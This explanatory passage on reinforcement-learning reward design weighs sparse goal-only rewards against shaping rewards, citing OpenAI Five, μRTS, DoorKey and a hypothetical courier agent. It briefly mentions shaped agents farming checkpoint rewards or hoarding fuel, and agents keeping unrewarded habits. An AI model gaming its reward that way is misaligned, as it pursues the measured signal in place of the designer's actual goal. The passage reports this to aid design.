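Since any added reward term can go wrong, a designer might use none. An agent rewarded only at the goal can't earn reward by farming checkpoints or hoarding fuel, and it is free to find a method the designer did not foresee. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can seem to help because agents learn faster, while it lowers the best performance they can reach. Agents can learn some hard tasks without shaping. OpenAI Five learned to beat a scripted opponent without intermediate rewards, and physical robots learned to reach goals with only a fixed penalty per step.

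On many other tasks, agents given only a sparse reward don't learn within the time available. In μRTS, such agents built almost no combat units in any of ten runs. In the large DoorKey map, no agent without a bonus learned the task. On Lee and colleagues' tabletop tasks, agents rewarded only for success had a 17 per cent success rate. These failures depend on the training method and its budget, so they don't prove that the tasks need added rewards, but few designers can keep training until an agent happens to succeed.

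A designer can estimate how often an agent will reach the goal by chance by running it untrained and counting its successes. In 1,000 random episodes, the courier would deliver about seven times if it couldn't park, which may be enough to start learning. If it could park, it would probably make no deliveries in that many episodes.

If the agent needs help only to find the goal, the added rewards can be temporary. Knox and colleagues note that once shaping ends, the best policy is again the one that maximises the original reward. The designer can remove the checkpoint rewards when the courier delivers regularly and continue training with rewards for deliveries alone. This takes extra training, and the agent may keep habits that no longer earn reward. The μRTS agents, for example, continued to gather every resource before building any combat units.
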